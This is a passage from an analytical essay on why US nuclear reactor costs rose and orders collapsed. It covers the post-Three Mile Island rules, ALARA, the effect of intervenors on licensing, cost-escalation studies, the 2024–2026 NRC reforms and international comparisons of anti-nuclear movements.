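The industry's interest in repeal also faded. An owner who has already paid for a second set of cables gets little back if the NRC decides that one set would have been enough. Companies planning new reactors have the most to gain, but American utilities had almost stopped ordering them by the late 1970s.

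Procedure also made rules harder to withdraw. Linda Cohen explains in her 1979 thesis on licensing that parties to an individual case could not normally challenge the AEC's regulations. A general rule had to go through a separate rulemaking, and then it applied to every later case and sometimes to finished ones. This kept the same question from coming up at every plant, but it also meant that nobody could get rid of a bad rule by showing that it made no sense at one site.

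The accident at Three Mile Island added many requirements at once. The NRC suspended new operating licences, and in 1980 it issued an action plan that told plant owners, among other things, to:

- install instruments that showed directly whether a relief valve was open, and others that warned when the core was getting too little cooling
- put an adviser with engineering training on every shift, and train operators better
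- review the layout of their control rooms
- set up emergency centres, and plan with local officials how to warn and protect people living within about ten miles

The valve instrument requirement meets every test of a well-aimed rule, since a misleading light had contributed to a core melting the year before. Other requirements were broader. A control-room review is sensible, but it leaves a company halfway through construction guessing what the finished room must look like. In August 1980, almost a year and a half after the accident, the NRC granted its first full-power licence since the accident. The pause was temporary, and the NRC went on to license dozens more reactors, but the requirements remained in place.

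In 1985 the NRC adopted a rule requiring its staff to show that most new backfits would substantially improve safety and that the improvement justified the cost. Requirements needed for basic "adequate protection" are exempt from the cost test. The rule slowed the addition of requirements but did not remove old ones, and it came too late for most of the plants already under construction.

### As low as reasonably achievable

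Critics of the ratchet often single out ALARA, the rule that operators keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable", which applies alongside a legal dose limit. In the version Cohen quotes, the AEC would approve a plant's proposed releases if no individual was likely to receive more than 0.5 rem in a year. The operator also had to make "every reasonable effort" to go lower, considering the state of technology and the cost of improvements relative to the public benefit.

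Critics say ALARA has no stopping point. If any dose might do some harm, the operator must keep paying to reduce doses for as long as it can afford to. A cheaper way of cutting doses will even tighten the standard without a new rule, because lower doses then count as achievable.

The text does set a limit, however, because it requires operators to compare costs and benefits. In 1975 the NRC set a figure for reactor releases. Equipment was worth installing if it cost no more than $1,000 per person-rem of dose it prevented (one person-rem is one rem to one person, or a thousandth of a rem to each of a thousand people). A filter that spared the neighbours 20 person-rem a year was therefore worth up to $20,000 a year. As written, ALARA is unusually proportionate, though an inspector or a cautious manager may not apply "reasonably" that way.

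ALARA also gave opponents a new argument at licensing hearings. They could not contest the 0.5 rem limit there, because the AEC had settled it in a general proceeding, but they could argue that a particular plant had not done everything reasonable to stay below it. These arguments don't seem to have delayed licensing much. In Cohen's statistics, disputes over safety in normal operation, the category that includes radioactive releases, had no detectable effect on how long licensing took. No one has produced a good estimate of how much ALARA added to the cost of building a reactor, but it was probably not one of the main causes of the increase.

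### How much did intervenors add?

Cohen's main data covered 116 reactors for which utilities applied for construction permits between 1966 and 1974. She recorded who intervened, what they objected to and what the licensing board decided, then used regressions to estimate the effect on time and cost.

Intervenors almost never changed the design of a plant. Only 4 percent of the issues that well-funded groups with lawyers raised led to a decision with a major effect, for a total of four decisions. Two were procedural, and the other two required a plant to build cooling towers. Objectors without a major group behind them won no such decisions.

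Intervenors were much better at delaying cases. A case with a major intervenor took about 12 months longer than one without. The delay depended more on the subject of the dispute than on the number of objections, and purely procedural disputes had no measurable effect.

| What intervenors contested | Extra licensing time | Estimated extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Safety in emergencies, including meltdowns and earthquakes | 18 months | 16% |
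| Quality control, security and evacuation plans | 12 months | 10% |
| Environmental reviews | 7 months | 6% |

In every case in the top row, licensing boards ruled that the issue was not theirs to decide, because it challenged the AEC's general rules or belonged in a rulemaking. The plant was still delayed by a year and a half. Cohen therefore traced the delays to the unsettled question of acceptable risk. In 1977, Congress was considering removing issues from hearings. She doubted that this would shorten the delays, since boards were already refusing to decide the issues that took longest.

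Her cost estimates are less reliable than her licensing times. Only about a third of the plants were finished, so most of the costs were utilities' own forecasts, which had been badly wrong before. The cost regression explains roughly a third of the variation between plants. A difficult site or a novel design might draw objections, slow down the reviewers and cost more to build, and the regression would then count some of the extra cost as an effect of the delay. Her results suggest this happened, because she estimated that each month of delay before a construction permit raised the cost by almost 1 percent, which is a lot for a stage at which the utility has spent only part of the money. Idle equipment and broken contracts could explain some of that increase.

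Montgomery and Quirk, who worked at the same institute and drew on some of the same research, thought the samples were too small and the plants too different for sophisticated statistics, so they wrote a history instead of running regressions. They made a simple comparison of contested and uncontested applications.

| Year of application | Uncontested: average months to a permit | Contested: average months to a permit |
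|---|---|---|
| 1966 | 8.7 (7 reactors) | 13.8 (6) |
| 1967 | 13.7 (10) | 13.0 (11) |
| 1968 | 16.0 (5) | 31.3 (4) |
| 1969 | 41.0 (1) | 25.0 (8) |
| 1970 | 28.3 (3) | 40.8 (9) |

Utilities that faced opposition usually waited longer. But a utility that applied unopposed in 1970 waited more than three times as long as one that applied unopposed in 1966, and twice as long as one that faced intervenors in 1966. Montgomery and Quirk attribute most of the cost increase before 1970 to bottlenecks, because reviewers, equipment makers and construction firms could not keep up with the orders.

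For the years after 1970, they mainly blame industry-wide changes that intervenors had won, especially environmental reviews and stricter safety standards. Opposition at one plant could therefore delay another where nobody had objected. *Electrical World* counted 48 plants with construction delays in the fifteen months after the Calvert Cliffs decision. Comparing contested and uncontested plants misses this effect because both groups had to wait.

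Montgomery and Quirk do not say how much each cause added to costs. They note that safety reviewers often disagreed among themselves about the same issues that intervenors raised, and might have held up a plant anyway. At least two utilities, at Indian Point and Surry, had to rebuild parts of their plants because the original design was inadequate. Not all intervenors opposed nuclear power. Small utilities and towns prompted one of the general changes, a compulsory antitrust review, because they feared large utilities would monopolise nuclear power.

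### Steel, concrete and supervision

In *Power Plant Cost Escalation* (1981), Charles Komanoff, an energy analyst critical of nuclear power, tried to measure how safety rules affected reactor costs. He compared 46 reactors completed during the 1970s and found that the real cost per kilowatt, excluding interest, rose by 142 percent between 1971 and 1978. The best predictor of a plant's cost was the size of the whole nuclear sector at the time of construction. Komanoff argued that each additional reactor increased the chance of an accident somewhere and revealed more about what could go wrong, so regulators kept tightening the rules to stop the total risk from growing.

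This account persuasively explains why a sensible regulator would keep tightening its rules and not loosen them, even without pressure from protesters. The statistics can't prove it, though, because the nuclear sector grew steadily throughout the period. The sector's size would predict costs about as well if the true cause were falling productivity, or anything else that got steadily worse.

Bernard Cohen, a physicist who strongly favoured nuclear power (not the Cohen who wrote the thesis), reported in *The Nuclear Energy Option* (1990) that a plant in the late 1970s needed 41 percent more steel, 27 percent more concrete, 50 percent more piping and 36 percent more electrical cable than one of the same output in the early 1970s. He attributed the increases to regulation.

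Some of this must be right, since backup systems need pipes and cables, and stronger supports need steel. But those figures alone can't explain a several-fold rise in cost. Cohen added time and labour, and concluded that the ratchet had quadrupled the cost of a plant, apart from inflation. He thought that longer construction, twelve years instead of seven, had by itself roughly doubled the final cost. In the formula above, five extra years double the cost only if the financing rate is about 21 percent. Much of his doubling probably reflects the inflation and high interest rates of the period, which would have hurt any slow project, so his total is less useful than his lists of materials.

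Eash-Gates and colleagues had better data, from a federal database that divided the cost of one standard Westinghouse plant into 61 accounts. Between 1976 and 1987, indirect costs, which include engineering offices, supervisors, temporary buildings, planning and payroll taxes, accounted for 72 percent of the increase. The rest came from the pipes, pumps and concrete, and the labour to install them.

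The 72 percent cannot be attributed wholly to regulation or wholly to other causes. In 1988, the database's compilers listed several causes: proliferating safety rules and codes, owners' reactions to them, rework as designs kept changing, rigid quality checks, managers preoccupied with inspections, and low worker morale, which they blamed on all the others. Most of these involve regulation in some way, but a better-organised company could have dealt with the same rules using fewer supervisors, and nobody knows how many fewer.

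Eash-Gates and colleagues modelled the direct cost of the containment building, which more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30 percent of the increase to safety staff interfering with work on site, about 40 percent to workers performing worse for other reasons, and the remaining 30 percent to changes in design and construction methods. The 30 percent for safety applies only to the containment building, whose direct cost was just 3 to 4 percent of the cost of a plant in 1976 and 1987, although people sometimes quote it as regulation's share of the cost of a whole plant. It also leaves out many effects of safety rules, because the researchers counted the extra quality-control programmes under design and construction methods.

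About 80 percent of the increase came after 1987, when Westinghouse adopted a new design that could cool itself without an operator and needed a much thicker steel shell. So the figure has little to do with the ratchet of the 1970s. For the earlier period, the model points to falling productivity. Between 1976 and 1987, the steel that nuclear workers installed per hour fell by 40 percent and the concrete by half, with a sudden drop between 1979 and 1980. That drop is what one would expect if the response to Three Mile Island had disrupted construction sites, though it doesn't show which part of the response did so.

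They also checked whether companies got better with practice. In three of the four standard designs they examined, the first plant was the cheapest, which is the reverse of what happens in most industries. Steadily tightening regulation could explain this pattern, because each later plant would have to meet more rules. Builders altering every plant to suit its site and owner could also explain it.

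### Public pressure or engineering?

This evidence makes it unlikely that regulation was a minor cause of the higher costs, but it doesn't support a single figure for regulation's share. Even a reliable figure would not show AI safety advocates what effect public conflict had, because regulators had several reasons to tighten the rules.

One reason regulation tightened was that reactors got bigger. The AEC's experts had doubts about containment by 1967, when the public was paying little attention. Another reason was that the Idaho tests and the Browns Ferry fire revealed defects that existed whether or not anyone was protesting.

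The influence of public pressure is easiest to see in the environmental requirements. Without citizens' groups and their lawyers, the AEC would probably have kept interpreting environmental law as narrowly as it could, and more plants would have discharged warm water directly into lakes. The stricter limits on routine radioactive releases followed Gofman and Tamplin's public campaign. Linda Cohen estimated that disputes about environmental reviews added less time and cost than disputes about catastrophic accidents, though she could not count the delays that spread to uncontested plants.

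In most of the expensive cases, engineering problems and public conflict both played a part. Engineers found the problem with emergency cooling, and then critics at an open hearing kept the AEC from settling it quietly. At Three Mile Island the stuck valve was an engineering failure, but public fear made a slow and modest response politically impossible. Bernard Cohen thought that public concern, rather than new technical information, had driven the repeated tightening of the rules. That goes too far, given the fire and the failed tests. It seems more likely that engineering supplied most of the safety concerns, while public conflict affected how quickly regulators acted, how much proof they demanded and how unwilling they were to loosen the rules later.

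Both sides tend to overlook Linda Cohen's point that the safety delays happened because the regulator was examining safety more thoroughly than it otherwise would have. Anyone who calls all of the extra cost waste is assuming that this examination was worth nothing.

### Has anyone turned the ratchet back?

For decades, the tighter rules mostly stayed in place. Since 2024, Congress and President Trump have both tried to loosen them, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has begun to change rules that had stood for fifty years or more.

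Congress acted first by passing the ADVANCE Act, which President Biden signed in July 2024. The act required the NRC to license reactors more efficiently and to rewrite its mission statement to say that its regulation would not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy. It left the details to the agency.

President Trump gave much more specific instructions. On 23 May 2025 he signed four executive orders on nuclear power. One of them, Executive Order 14300, directed the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations and set deadlines for its licensing decisions. The pressure came from the top of government and from industry, which wanted more electricity. *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation* (McDermott, 2026) links this pressure to Trump's aim of quadrupling nuclear output as data centres and artificial intelligence drive up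 demand.

ALARA was the most symbolic target. In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing it with a "graded approach", which would require stricter precautions as workers' doses approach the legal limit. The limits would not change. The Energy Department had already dropped ALARA. The NRC's chairman, Ho Nieh, said the commission was "just removing the ambiguity", and he did not expect much to change at existing large reactors, though designers of small new ones might be able to move faster. The NRC hoped to finish within months and was still preparing the change in late August, according to Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*.

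Nieh has every reason to advertise the proposal's benefits, so the expectation that existing plants will hardly notice the end of ALARA is worth taking seriously. If it is right, either ALARA was never a large burden on those plants or its effects are already built into their equipment and habits. Both are probably true to some extent. The proposal does, however, remove the standing duty to keep reducing radiation doses, which made ALARA a ratchet.

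The NRC has also changed the hearings in which intervenors contest licences. Its final rule of 3 November 2026 applies to cases announced from 3 December. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) explains that the rule sorts cases into three tracks by complexity and sets strict deadlines for the people who run the hearings. A new type of reactor would usually be on an 18-month schedule, and a licence renewal on a 12-month one. Legis1's *Nuclear Regulators Set Faster Deadlines for Licensing Hearings* adds that the deadlines replace non-binding milestones, and that the NRC presents the rule as a response to the ADVANCE Act.

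Two harsher NRC proposals were not adopted. One would have limited representation by people who aren't lawyers, and the other would have made intervenors argue the merits of an objection before the agency decided whether to hear it. Either could have shut out small groups, which the existing system could already hurt. Linda Cohen describes a citizens' group in North Carolina that agreed to an expedited hearing in 1974 without a lawyer. It discovered too late that it could not present any evidence that the other side disputed, including its collection of journal articles on radiation.

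The remedy she criticised in the 1970s was a shorter list of permissible objections, which Congress was then considering. It would not have helped with objections that boards already rejected, whereas a deadline limits the time a board can spend rejecting them. But a deadline does not settle how much risk of a catastrophe is acceptable, so the argument may move to the courts.

A rule that the NRC published on 17 November 2026 would also narrow the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel of outside experts whose doubts about Fermi 1 started the first big dispute. The committee would concentrate on "novel or noteworthy" safety issues and stop its regular reviews of the agency's safety research. The NRC would no longer have to send it applications for licence renewal. According to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026), the rule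 takes effect on 1 February 2027 unless significant adverse comments arrive by 17 December. The NRC expects the rule to save $16.1 million in total, a tiny fraction of the cost of one reactor.

The NRC also completed a rule in autumn 2026 that lets companies support a commercial application with test data from reactors they have demonstrated for the Energy Department or the military. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* calls it the first major change to reactor regulations completed under the executive order. Applicants still have to meet every existing requirement and explain how the commercial plant differs from the demonstration. Voluntary guidance that took effect on 23 November explains how they can use earlier approvals, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

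Together, these measures loosen procedure far more than physical requirements. They should shorten reviews, and the illustration above shows why that would save money. Apart from ALARA, they do little about the steel, cable and on-site supervision that made plants expensive to build, so a company could get its licence in 18 months and still take twelve years to finish the plant.

The faster schedule also depends on experienced reviewers, and the NRC is losing them. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports unusually high staff departures and a White House budget proposal to cut nearly 200 more full-time staff. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and would replace them with interns and fellows. In the late 1960s, licensing slowed when applications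 grew much faster than the regulatory staff. If the reactor orders Trump wants arrive, the NRC may face the same problem again, this time under binding deadlines.

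## Did public opposition stop construction, or had the economics already failed?

American utilities ordered 41 reactors in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979. Orders had therefore almost stopped before the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. Some people blame the anti-nuclear movement for the collapse and others blame the economics, but neither explanation fits the dates perfectly.

### Orders and cancellations, year by year

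The figures below come from two reports by the Energy Information Administration, a federal statistics agency. *Annual Energy Review 2003* covers orders up to 1971, and *Nuclear Plant Cancellations* (1983) covers the rest. A utility counts as having ordered a reactor once it committed to buying the reactor and the equipment that makes the steam, because that was the first step it couldn't reverse cheaply.

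| Year | Reactors ordered | Orders cancelled |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 7 | 0 |
| 1966 | 20 | 0 |
| 1967 | 29 | 0 |
| 1968 | 16 | 0 |
| 1969 | 9 | 0 |
| 1970 | 14 | 0 |
| 1971 | 21 | 0 |
| 1972 | 38 | 7 |
| 1973 | 41 | 0 |
| 1974 | 28 | 7 |
| 1975 | 4 | 13 |
| 1976 | 3 | 1 |
| 1977 | 4 | 10 |
| 1978 | 2 | 14 |
| 1979 | 0 | 8 |
| 1980 | 0 | 16 |
| 1981 | 0 | 6 |
| 1982 | 0 | 18 |

Other counts differ by a reactor or two in some years but show the same pattern. Orders fell from 28 in 1974 to 4 in 1975. Utilities placed no more orders through 2003, and by then they had cancelled 124 of the 259 reactors they had ever ordered. Koomey and Hultman report in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause...* that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973.

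Construction went on much longer than ordering. The NRC gave 51 reactors full-power licences after the accident, and nuclear power's share of American electricity rose from 12.5 percent in 1978 to 19 percent in 1990. So there are two things to explain, which may have different causes: why utilities almost stopped ordering reactors in 1975, and why they then abandoned so many they had already ordered.

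### The case that the economics failed first

Koomey (2013) answers "no" to the question in the paper's title, *Was Three Mile Island the main driver of US nuclear power's decline?* He and Nathan Hultman, who both study energy costs, calculate that 40 percent of American reactor cancellations between 1960 and 2010 came before the Three Mile Island accident. They think the industry already faced serious economic obstacles.

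Slower growth in electricity demand is the strongest part of the economic argument. Demand grew by about 7 percent a year from around 1960 to the early 1970s, and utilities planned for that to continue. Then the Arab oil embargo of 1973 raised fuel and electricity prices and slowed the economy. By the late 1970s demand was growing by only about 3 percent a year. A utility with a peak demand of 10,000 megawatts needs about 9,700 more after ten years of 7 percent growth, but only about 3,400 more after ten years of 3 percent growth. The slower rate removes the need for almost two-thirds of the new plants.

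Utilities soon had far more capacity than they could use. They normally aimed for a reserve of 15 to 20 percent above peak demand. Koomey and Hultman show this margin jumping to 27 percent in 1974 and 35 percent in 1975, exactly when orders collapsed, then staying between 30 and 41 percent through 1984. Regional planners adjusted their forecasts more slowly. Until 1972, they expected peak demand to grow by about 7 percent a year or more, and they lowered that in stages to between 1.8 and 4.2 percent by the early 1980s. This slow revision would explain why the cancellations were spread over a decade.

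Utilities were also short of money. In 1965 shares in large private utilities traded at 2.3 times the book value of the companies' assets, but by 1975 they traded at only 0.8 times. Selling new shares below book value to pay for construction would dilute existing shareholders' holdings, so managers had a strong reason to build as little as they could. The Energy Information Administration blames the utilities' money problems on fuel costs, inflation and state commissions that were slow to approve higher rates, partly because consumer groups were campaigning against the increases. The public therefore contributed to these problems by opposing higher electricity bills.

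High interest rates fit the dates less well. The yield on a typical new utility bond almost doubled between 1965 and 1970, from 4.7 to 9.2 percent, and utilities then placed the most orders in their history. Interest rates in general peaked at around 20 percent between 1979 and 1981. That peak probably contributed to the cancellation of plants then under construction, but it came too late to explain the collapse in orders in 1975.

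The vendors' early underpricing doesn't explain the timing either, because the fixed-price offers ended years before orders peaked, but it does help explain why utilities placed so many bad orders. Utilities kept buying ever larger reactors before anyone had much experience with the earlier ones, and builders started many plants with as little as 10 percent of the design finished.

Officials at the time gave a similar list of causes. *Electric Powerplant Cancellations and Delays* (1980), a report from GAO, the audit office of Congress, listed slower demand growth first, then financing trouble, a slow and uncoordinated regulatory system, doubts about the acceptability and future of nuclear power, and construction problems. The Energy Information Administration collected the reasons for all 100 cancellations between 1972 and 1982 from the utilities or from state commission decisions.

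| Reason for cancelling | Reactors |
|---|---|
| Lower forecast growth in demand | 52 |
| Trouble raising money | 44 |
| Changing or uncertain regulation | 38 |
| Other power sources had become cheaper | 18 |
| The state refused a certificate | 6 |

Most of the reactors were stopped for more than one reason, and no utility blamed regulation alone. I would not rely heavily on the exact numbers.

A utility could usually recover the cost of a cancelled plant from its customers only if it had spent the money prudently, so it had a reason to blame the cancellation on unforeseen events. Regulation may also have contributed to cancellations listed in other rows, since a rule that makes a plant more expensive also makes it harder to finance and less competitive with coal.

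Weak demand can't be the whole explanation. Utilities cancelled about 110,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity over these years but only about 23,000 megawatts of fossil-fuel capacity. Part of the gap may reflect how much of each they had on order. But the agency also found that reactors took longer to build than coal plants, cost 30 to 100 percent more, and had less predictable final costs. Slower growth in demand meant utilities needed fewer plants of any kind, and these disadvantages made reactors the obvious ones to cancel.

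Hultman and Koomey's 40 percent is an accurate count, but it bears on the effect of the accident, not the effect of the movement, which had been winning in court since 1971. It also counts a planned reactor the same as a half-built one. Utilities had not started building any of the reactors they cancelled before 1980, but they had started on 18 of the 40 they cancelled between 1980 and 1982. The later cancellations therefore cost utilities much more, and they came when the new safety rules, peak interest rates and falling demand forecasts coincided.

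### Were the protesters too late?

Jack Devanney, a pro-nuclear writer, also thinks the American industry was dead by the mid-1970s, but he blames regulation. By 1975, he argues, reactors had become too expensive to compete, and opponents were "late to the party". He dates the first protest against nuclear power as such to 1975, at Wyhl in West Germany, and points to the failed ballot measures of 1976 and to polls showing two-to-one support for new plants through 1978. He concedes that opponents delayed plants and kept one or two from starting up, but says nobody needed those plants at the time.

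Devanney is right that the marches did not cause the collapse in reactor orders, since the mass arrests at Seabrook came two years after it. But he overlooks the lawsuits. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke 2026) cites a count of 88 reactors affected by the Calvert Cliffs ruling of 1971, all of them seeking permits, under construction or awaiting licences. If regulation killed the industry by 1975, the people who sued for tighter regulation were partly responsible.

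A bigger problem for his account is that reactor orders rose after the ruling, from 21 that year to 38 the next and 41 the year after. Utility managers may have underestimated what the new rules would cost. But a regulatory explanation still needs a sharp change in regulation between 1974 and 1975, and it's hard to find one. The NRC replaced the AEC in January 1975, but with nearly the same staff. Spare capacity did change sharply, and utilities were already postponing plants in 1974 for lack of demand or money.

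### Was the high cost a choice?

If reactors are bound to become more expensive, public opposition matters less, because the industry would have priced itself out of the market anyway. Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus (2016), in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors*, dispute that premise. They collected the overnight costs of 349 reactors in seven countries and found "no inherent cost escalation trend". Reason's *The New Nuclear Energy Revolution*, an article in a libertarian magazine, summarises their results:

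| Country | Change in overnight cost after inflation |
|---|---|
| United States | Rose more than sixfold from its low in the 1960s |
| France, West Germany, Canada | Roughly doubled |
| Japan | Doubled in the 1970s, then stayed flat |
| India | Rose 150% from 1976 to 1990, then fell 10% |
| South Korea | Fell 50% from 1972 |

Roger Pielke, a policy researcher, concludes that American reactor costs were a policy choice. His main evidence is that reactors under construction at the time of the Three Mile Island accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of earlier plants and took 2.2 times as long to build. He attributes the difference to rules that changed during construction. The rule changes surely caused some of it, but American costs had already more than doubled during the 1970s, and plants finished later would probably have cost more even without the accident. The 2.8 figure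 therefore probably overstates the accident's effect.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016), in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*, object that overnight costs leave out interest. They accuse Lovering and her colleagues of using data selectively and ignoring problems with the French figures. They also argue that including early experimental and demonstration reactors can mislead.

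The objection about early reactors is a good one. Japan's first was a 10-megawatt demonstration plant that cost about $12,400 per kilowatt, so any trend that starts there will fall steeply. South Korea's 50 percent decline starts from a single imported reactor, and the Korean figures come from the state-owned company that runs the plants. Interpretations of the Japanese trend also differ. Reason calls costs flat after the 1970s, whereas Pielke sees them rising from $1,300–$2,400 per kilowatt to a volatile $2,200–$5,700.

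Leaving out interest is a serious omission for anyone who wants to know what utilities paid, but it does little to support the idea that costs rise everywhere. American plants begun in the late 1970s often took 150 to 200 months to build, while the main French series took 65 to 90, so adding interest would probably make the American record look worse by comparison. The finding that costs rose much more in the United States than in most of the other countries seems likely to hold despite this criticism.

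Public opposition still may not have caused the difference, because Pielke's explanations also include the variety of American designs, the lack of a domestic supply chain like China's, growing technical complexity, and authority scattered among many companies and agencies. Most of the variety in designs resulted from choices by vendors and utilities.

The dates are a problem for this side's argument too. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*, by a co-author of the cost study, says that costs went "through the roof" after Three Mile Island and that the United States stopped building plants as a result. But orders had collapsed four years before the accident. Higher costs after the accident can explain why utilities gave up on half-built plants in the early 1980s, but not why they had ordered so few new ones since 1975.

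### The activists' claim to have won

Some activists credit the movement with stopping construction. An article in Waging Nonviolence, a publication about protest movements, presents the anti-nuclear campaign as a model for climate activists because it took on utilities, banks, General Electric and the government, and won. The writer admits that the two best-known campaigns lost locally, since Diablo Canyon in California began operating in 1985 and the owners of Seabrook finished one of its two reactors. But he argues that they built a national movement, and that after the 1977 occupation of Seabrook "not a single nuclear power plant was approved for decades".

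This is wrong. The NRC issued 13 construction permits in 1978 and two more in 1979, and it continued to grant operating licences into the 1990s. An occupation in May 1977 also could not have caused orders to collapse in 1975. A more defensible claim is that opponents stopped some plants, made all plants more expensive, and discouraged utilities from trying again. The evidence for these three effects is very uneven.

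### Stopping particular plants

The evidence is strongest here, though the number of plants is small. The notes in the Energy Information Administration's study connect eight of the 100 cancelled reactors to opponents or to California's 1976 law:

- Bell Station, the reactor on Cayuga Lake in New York that David Comey's campaign had halted
- two reactors at Verplanck, New York, where environmentalists disputed the use of the Hudson River for cooling
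- two at Sundesert and two at Stanislaus, both in California, which ran into the state's law
- Bailly, in Indiana, where the construction permit ran out during a delay that consumer groups had prolonged

Eight is probably too low, because it leaves out cases where opponents acted through a state commission or wore a company down. It also leaves out Shoreham, a plant on Long Island that its owner completed.

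Lanouette put the cost of Shoreham at $4.2 billion after 12 years of work. Opponents didn't cause all of that cost. In a comment on Pielke's article, a reader who says he was the NRC's project manager for Shoreham recalls that the owner had to put up a new building for emergency generators after learning that the original supplier had ignored quality requirements.

Opponents could, however, withhold cooperation on evacuation planning, which the plant needed. After Three Mile Island, the NRC would not license a reactor without an approved evacuation plan. The same reader says that the county government and Governor Mario Cuomo refused to take part in planning or exercises, and that the plant never ran above 5 percent of its power. This is one man's recollection, and it differs from the federal record on the licence, which he remembers as being for 25 percent power. According to the Energy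 Information Administration, Shoreham received its full-power licence in April 1989, shut down two months later and never restarted.

By then the owner had paid for construction, and the federal regulator had approved the plant. Running a finished reactor is cheap, and the Northeast was still burning a lot of oil to make electricity. Neither construction costs nor federal safety rules explain why a company would give up such a plant, so political opposition must have been the deciding reason.

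The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned power company, abandoned reactors for different reasons. In 1982 it cancelled four, at Hartsville and Phipps Bend in Tennessee, citing slower growth in demand. Four more were in doubt, including one at Hartsville that was 44 percent complete and had already cost at least $900 million. TVA had no trouble raising money, but its new forecasts showed such a long wait before at least four of its reactors would be needed that maintaining the unfinished plants no longer seemed worth the expense. Neighbouring utilities still burning costly oil and gas could have bought the power, but TVA had not managed to agree a sale by January 1983.

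### Raising the cost of every plant

This effect could have been much larger, because a general rule applies even where nobody protests. The evidence for it is moderate, because engineering problems were behind many of the rules opponents pushed for.

The reasons utilities gave for cancelling reactors partly show what caused the cancellations. If the reaction to Three Mile Island had been the main cause of the later cancellations, utilities should have cited regulation more often after 1979. The Energy Information Administration found that they cited it about as often in early years as in later ones. The only reason that became more common was that other power sources had become cheaper. Accumulated safety rules could have produced that pattern by slowly making reactors less competitive, but so could bad management or general inflation in building costs.

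Voters sometimes directly increased the financial risk of building reactors. Oregon's Ballot Measure 9 prohibited utilities from charging customers for property that was not yet in service. When two utilities cancelled their Pebble Springs reactors in 1982, the state's utility commissioner relied on the measure to make shareholders absorb the loss, though he eased the effect on them in other ways. Most states instead passed much of the cost of cancelled reactors on to customers. Oregon's rule would have made any investor more cautious about starting another one.

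### Preventing a recovery

The evidence is weakest for the decades after 1980. No American company started building a new reactor between 1978 and 2013, even though interest rates fell and demand for electricity kept growing. Opposition may have contributed, but there are several other explanations.

In the early 1980s utilities still had too much capacity. A government study in 1982 found that new reactors entering service in 1995 would be significantly cheaper than coal plants only in New England and the South Atlantic states. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, called nuclear power "an option that no electric utility would seriously consider". A 1978 law had opened the market to independent power companies, whose output grew from 71 billion kilowatt-hours in 1979 to almost 400 billion in 1995. Peter Bradford, a former NRC commissioner, argues that this competition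 stopped nuclear construction by making investors carry risks that utilities had passed on to their customers.

State bans can't have been the main obstacle, because utilities in states without one didn't order reactors either. Fear of future opposition is harder to rule out. A year after the accident, Time reported that a majority of Americans still favoured nuclear power but a similar majority opposed a plant in their own community. After 1989, investors could also see from Shoreham that even a finished, licensed plant might never earn anything. The best evidence that this fear mattered would be a company that had customers and financing for a new reactor but gave up because it expected opposition. Neither Pielke's article nor the one in Waging Nonviolence names such a company.

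The long pause in construction, whatever its cause, made a recovery harder. Work on two reactors at Vogtle, in Georgia, began in 2013 and cost about $35 billion. Pielke cites an Energy Department report that attributes the cost to faulty components, late deliveries, unfinished engineering and a workforce with no recent experience of building reactors. The second reactor cost less because the workers had learned from building the first.

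## Why did similar movements produce different outcomes in different countries?

French anti-nuclear protests in the 1970s were larger than most, yet the French state built nearly all the reactors it had planned. Denmark also had a protest movement, and its government dropped its plans for nuclear power before building any plants. If the American record leaves it unclear how much protest mattered relative to economics, comparing countries should help, because they all went through the same oil shock and used similar technology.

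The size of a movement is a poor predictor of its results. Kolb's *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements* compared 18 industrial democracies up to 1986 and found no significant link between the strength of a country's protests and how far its nuclear programme fell short of the industry's plans. Most explanations therefore start with the political system the protesters faced.

### Access and capacity

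In *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest*, Kitschelt (1986) compared France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany on two properties. The first was openness, meaning how easily a new demand gets into politics. He looked at how many parties and factions take up demands at elections, how independent the legislature is of the government, how easily new groups reach officials, and whether there is a workable way to build a majority out of competing demands. The second was the state's capacity to carry out its chosen policies, which depends on how centralised the state is, how much control it has over the industry concerned, and how readily courts can overrule it.

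He judged each country as a whole and did not calculate a score.

| Country | Openness | Capacity | What Kitschelt expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Opponents work through parties, and policy changes |
| United States | Open | Weak | Opponents lobby and sue, and policy stalls |
| France | Closed | Strong | Opponents confront the state, which carries on |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Opponents confront the state, policy stalls, and new parties may form |

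A strong state can complete a reactor programme despite public objections, or end one if the governing parties change their minds. A weak state has trouble doing either, so the usual result is delay.

The scheme fits all four countries reasonably well, but with only one country in each category, it could hardly fail to fit. Any other difference between Sweden and France would fit their outcomes equally well.

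Delmas and Heiman (2001), in *Government Credible Commitment to the French and American Nuclear Power Industries*, explain how opponents' access to political institutions can raise costs. A utility that buys a reactor can't move it or convert it to another use, and construction takes 4 to 16 years, so the utility needs to believe that the government won't change the terms halfway through. Economists usually think that divided powers and independent judges make the government's promises more believable, because no single politician can break them. Delmas and Heiman argue that this held for American nuclear power only until organised opponents appeared.

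One model of US nuclear policy places all possible policies on a line from pro-nuclear to anti-nuclear. Congress prefers one point on the line but tolerates a range around it, because intervening takes effort. The regulator picks a policy first. A court can then shift that policy, but only to the edge of the range, since Congress would overturn anything beyond it. Before about 1971, every policy in the range favoured the industry, so even a hostile judge could do it little harm. Then public opinion moved Congress towards the opponents, and disagreement inside Congress widened the range it would tolerate. Judges could shift policy further, opponents had more reason to sue, and investors wanted a higher return for the added risk.

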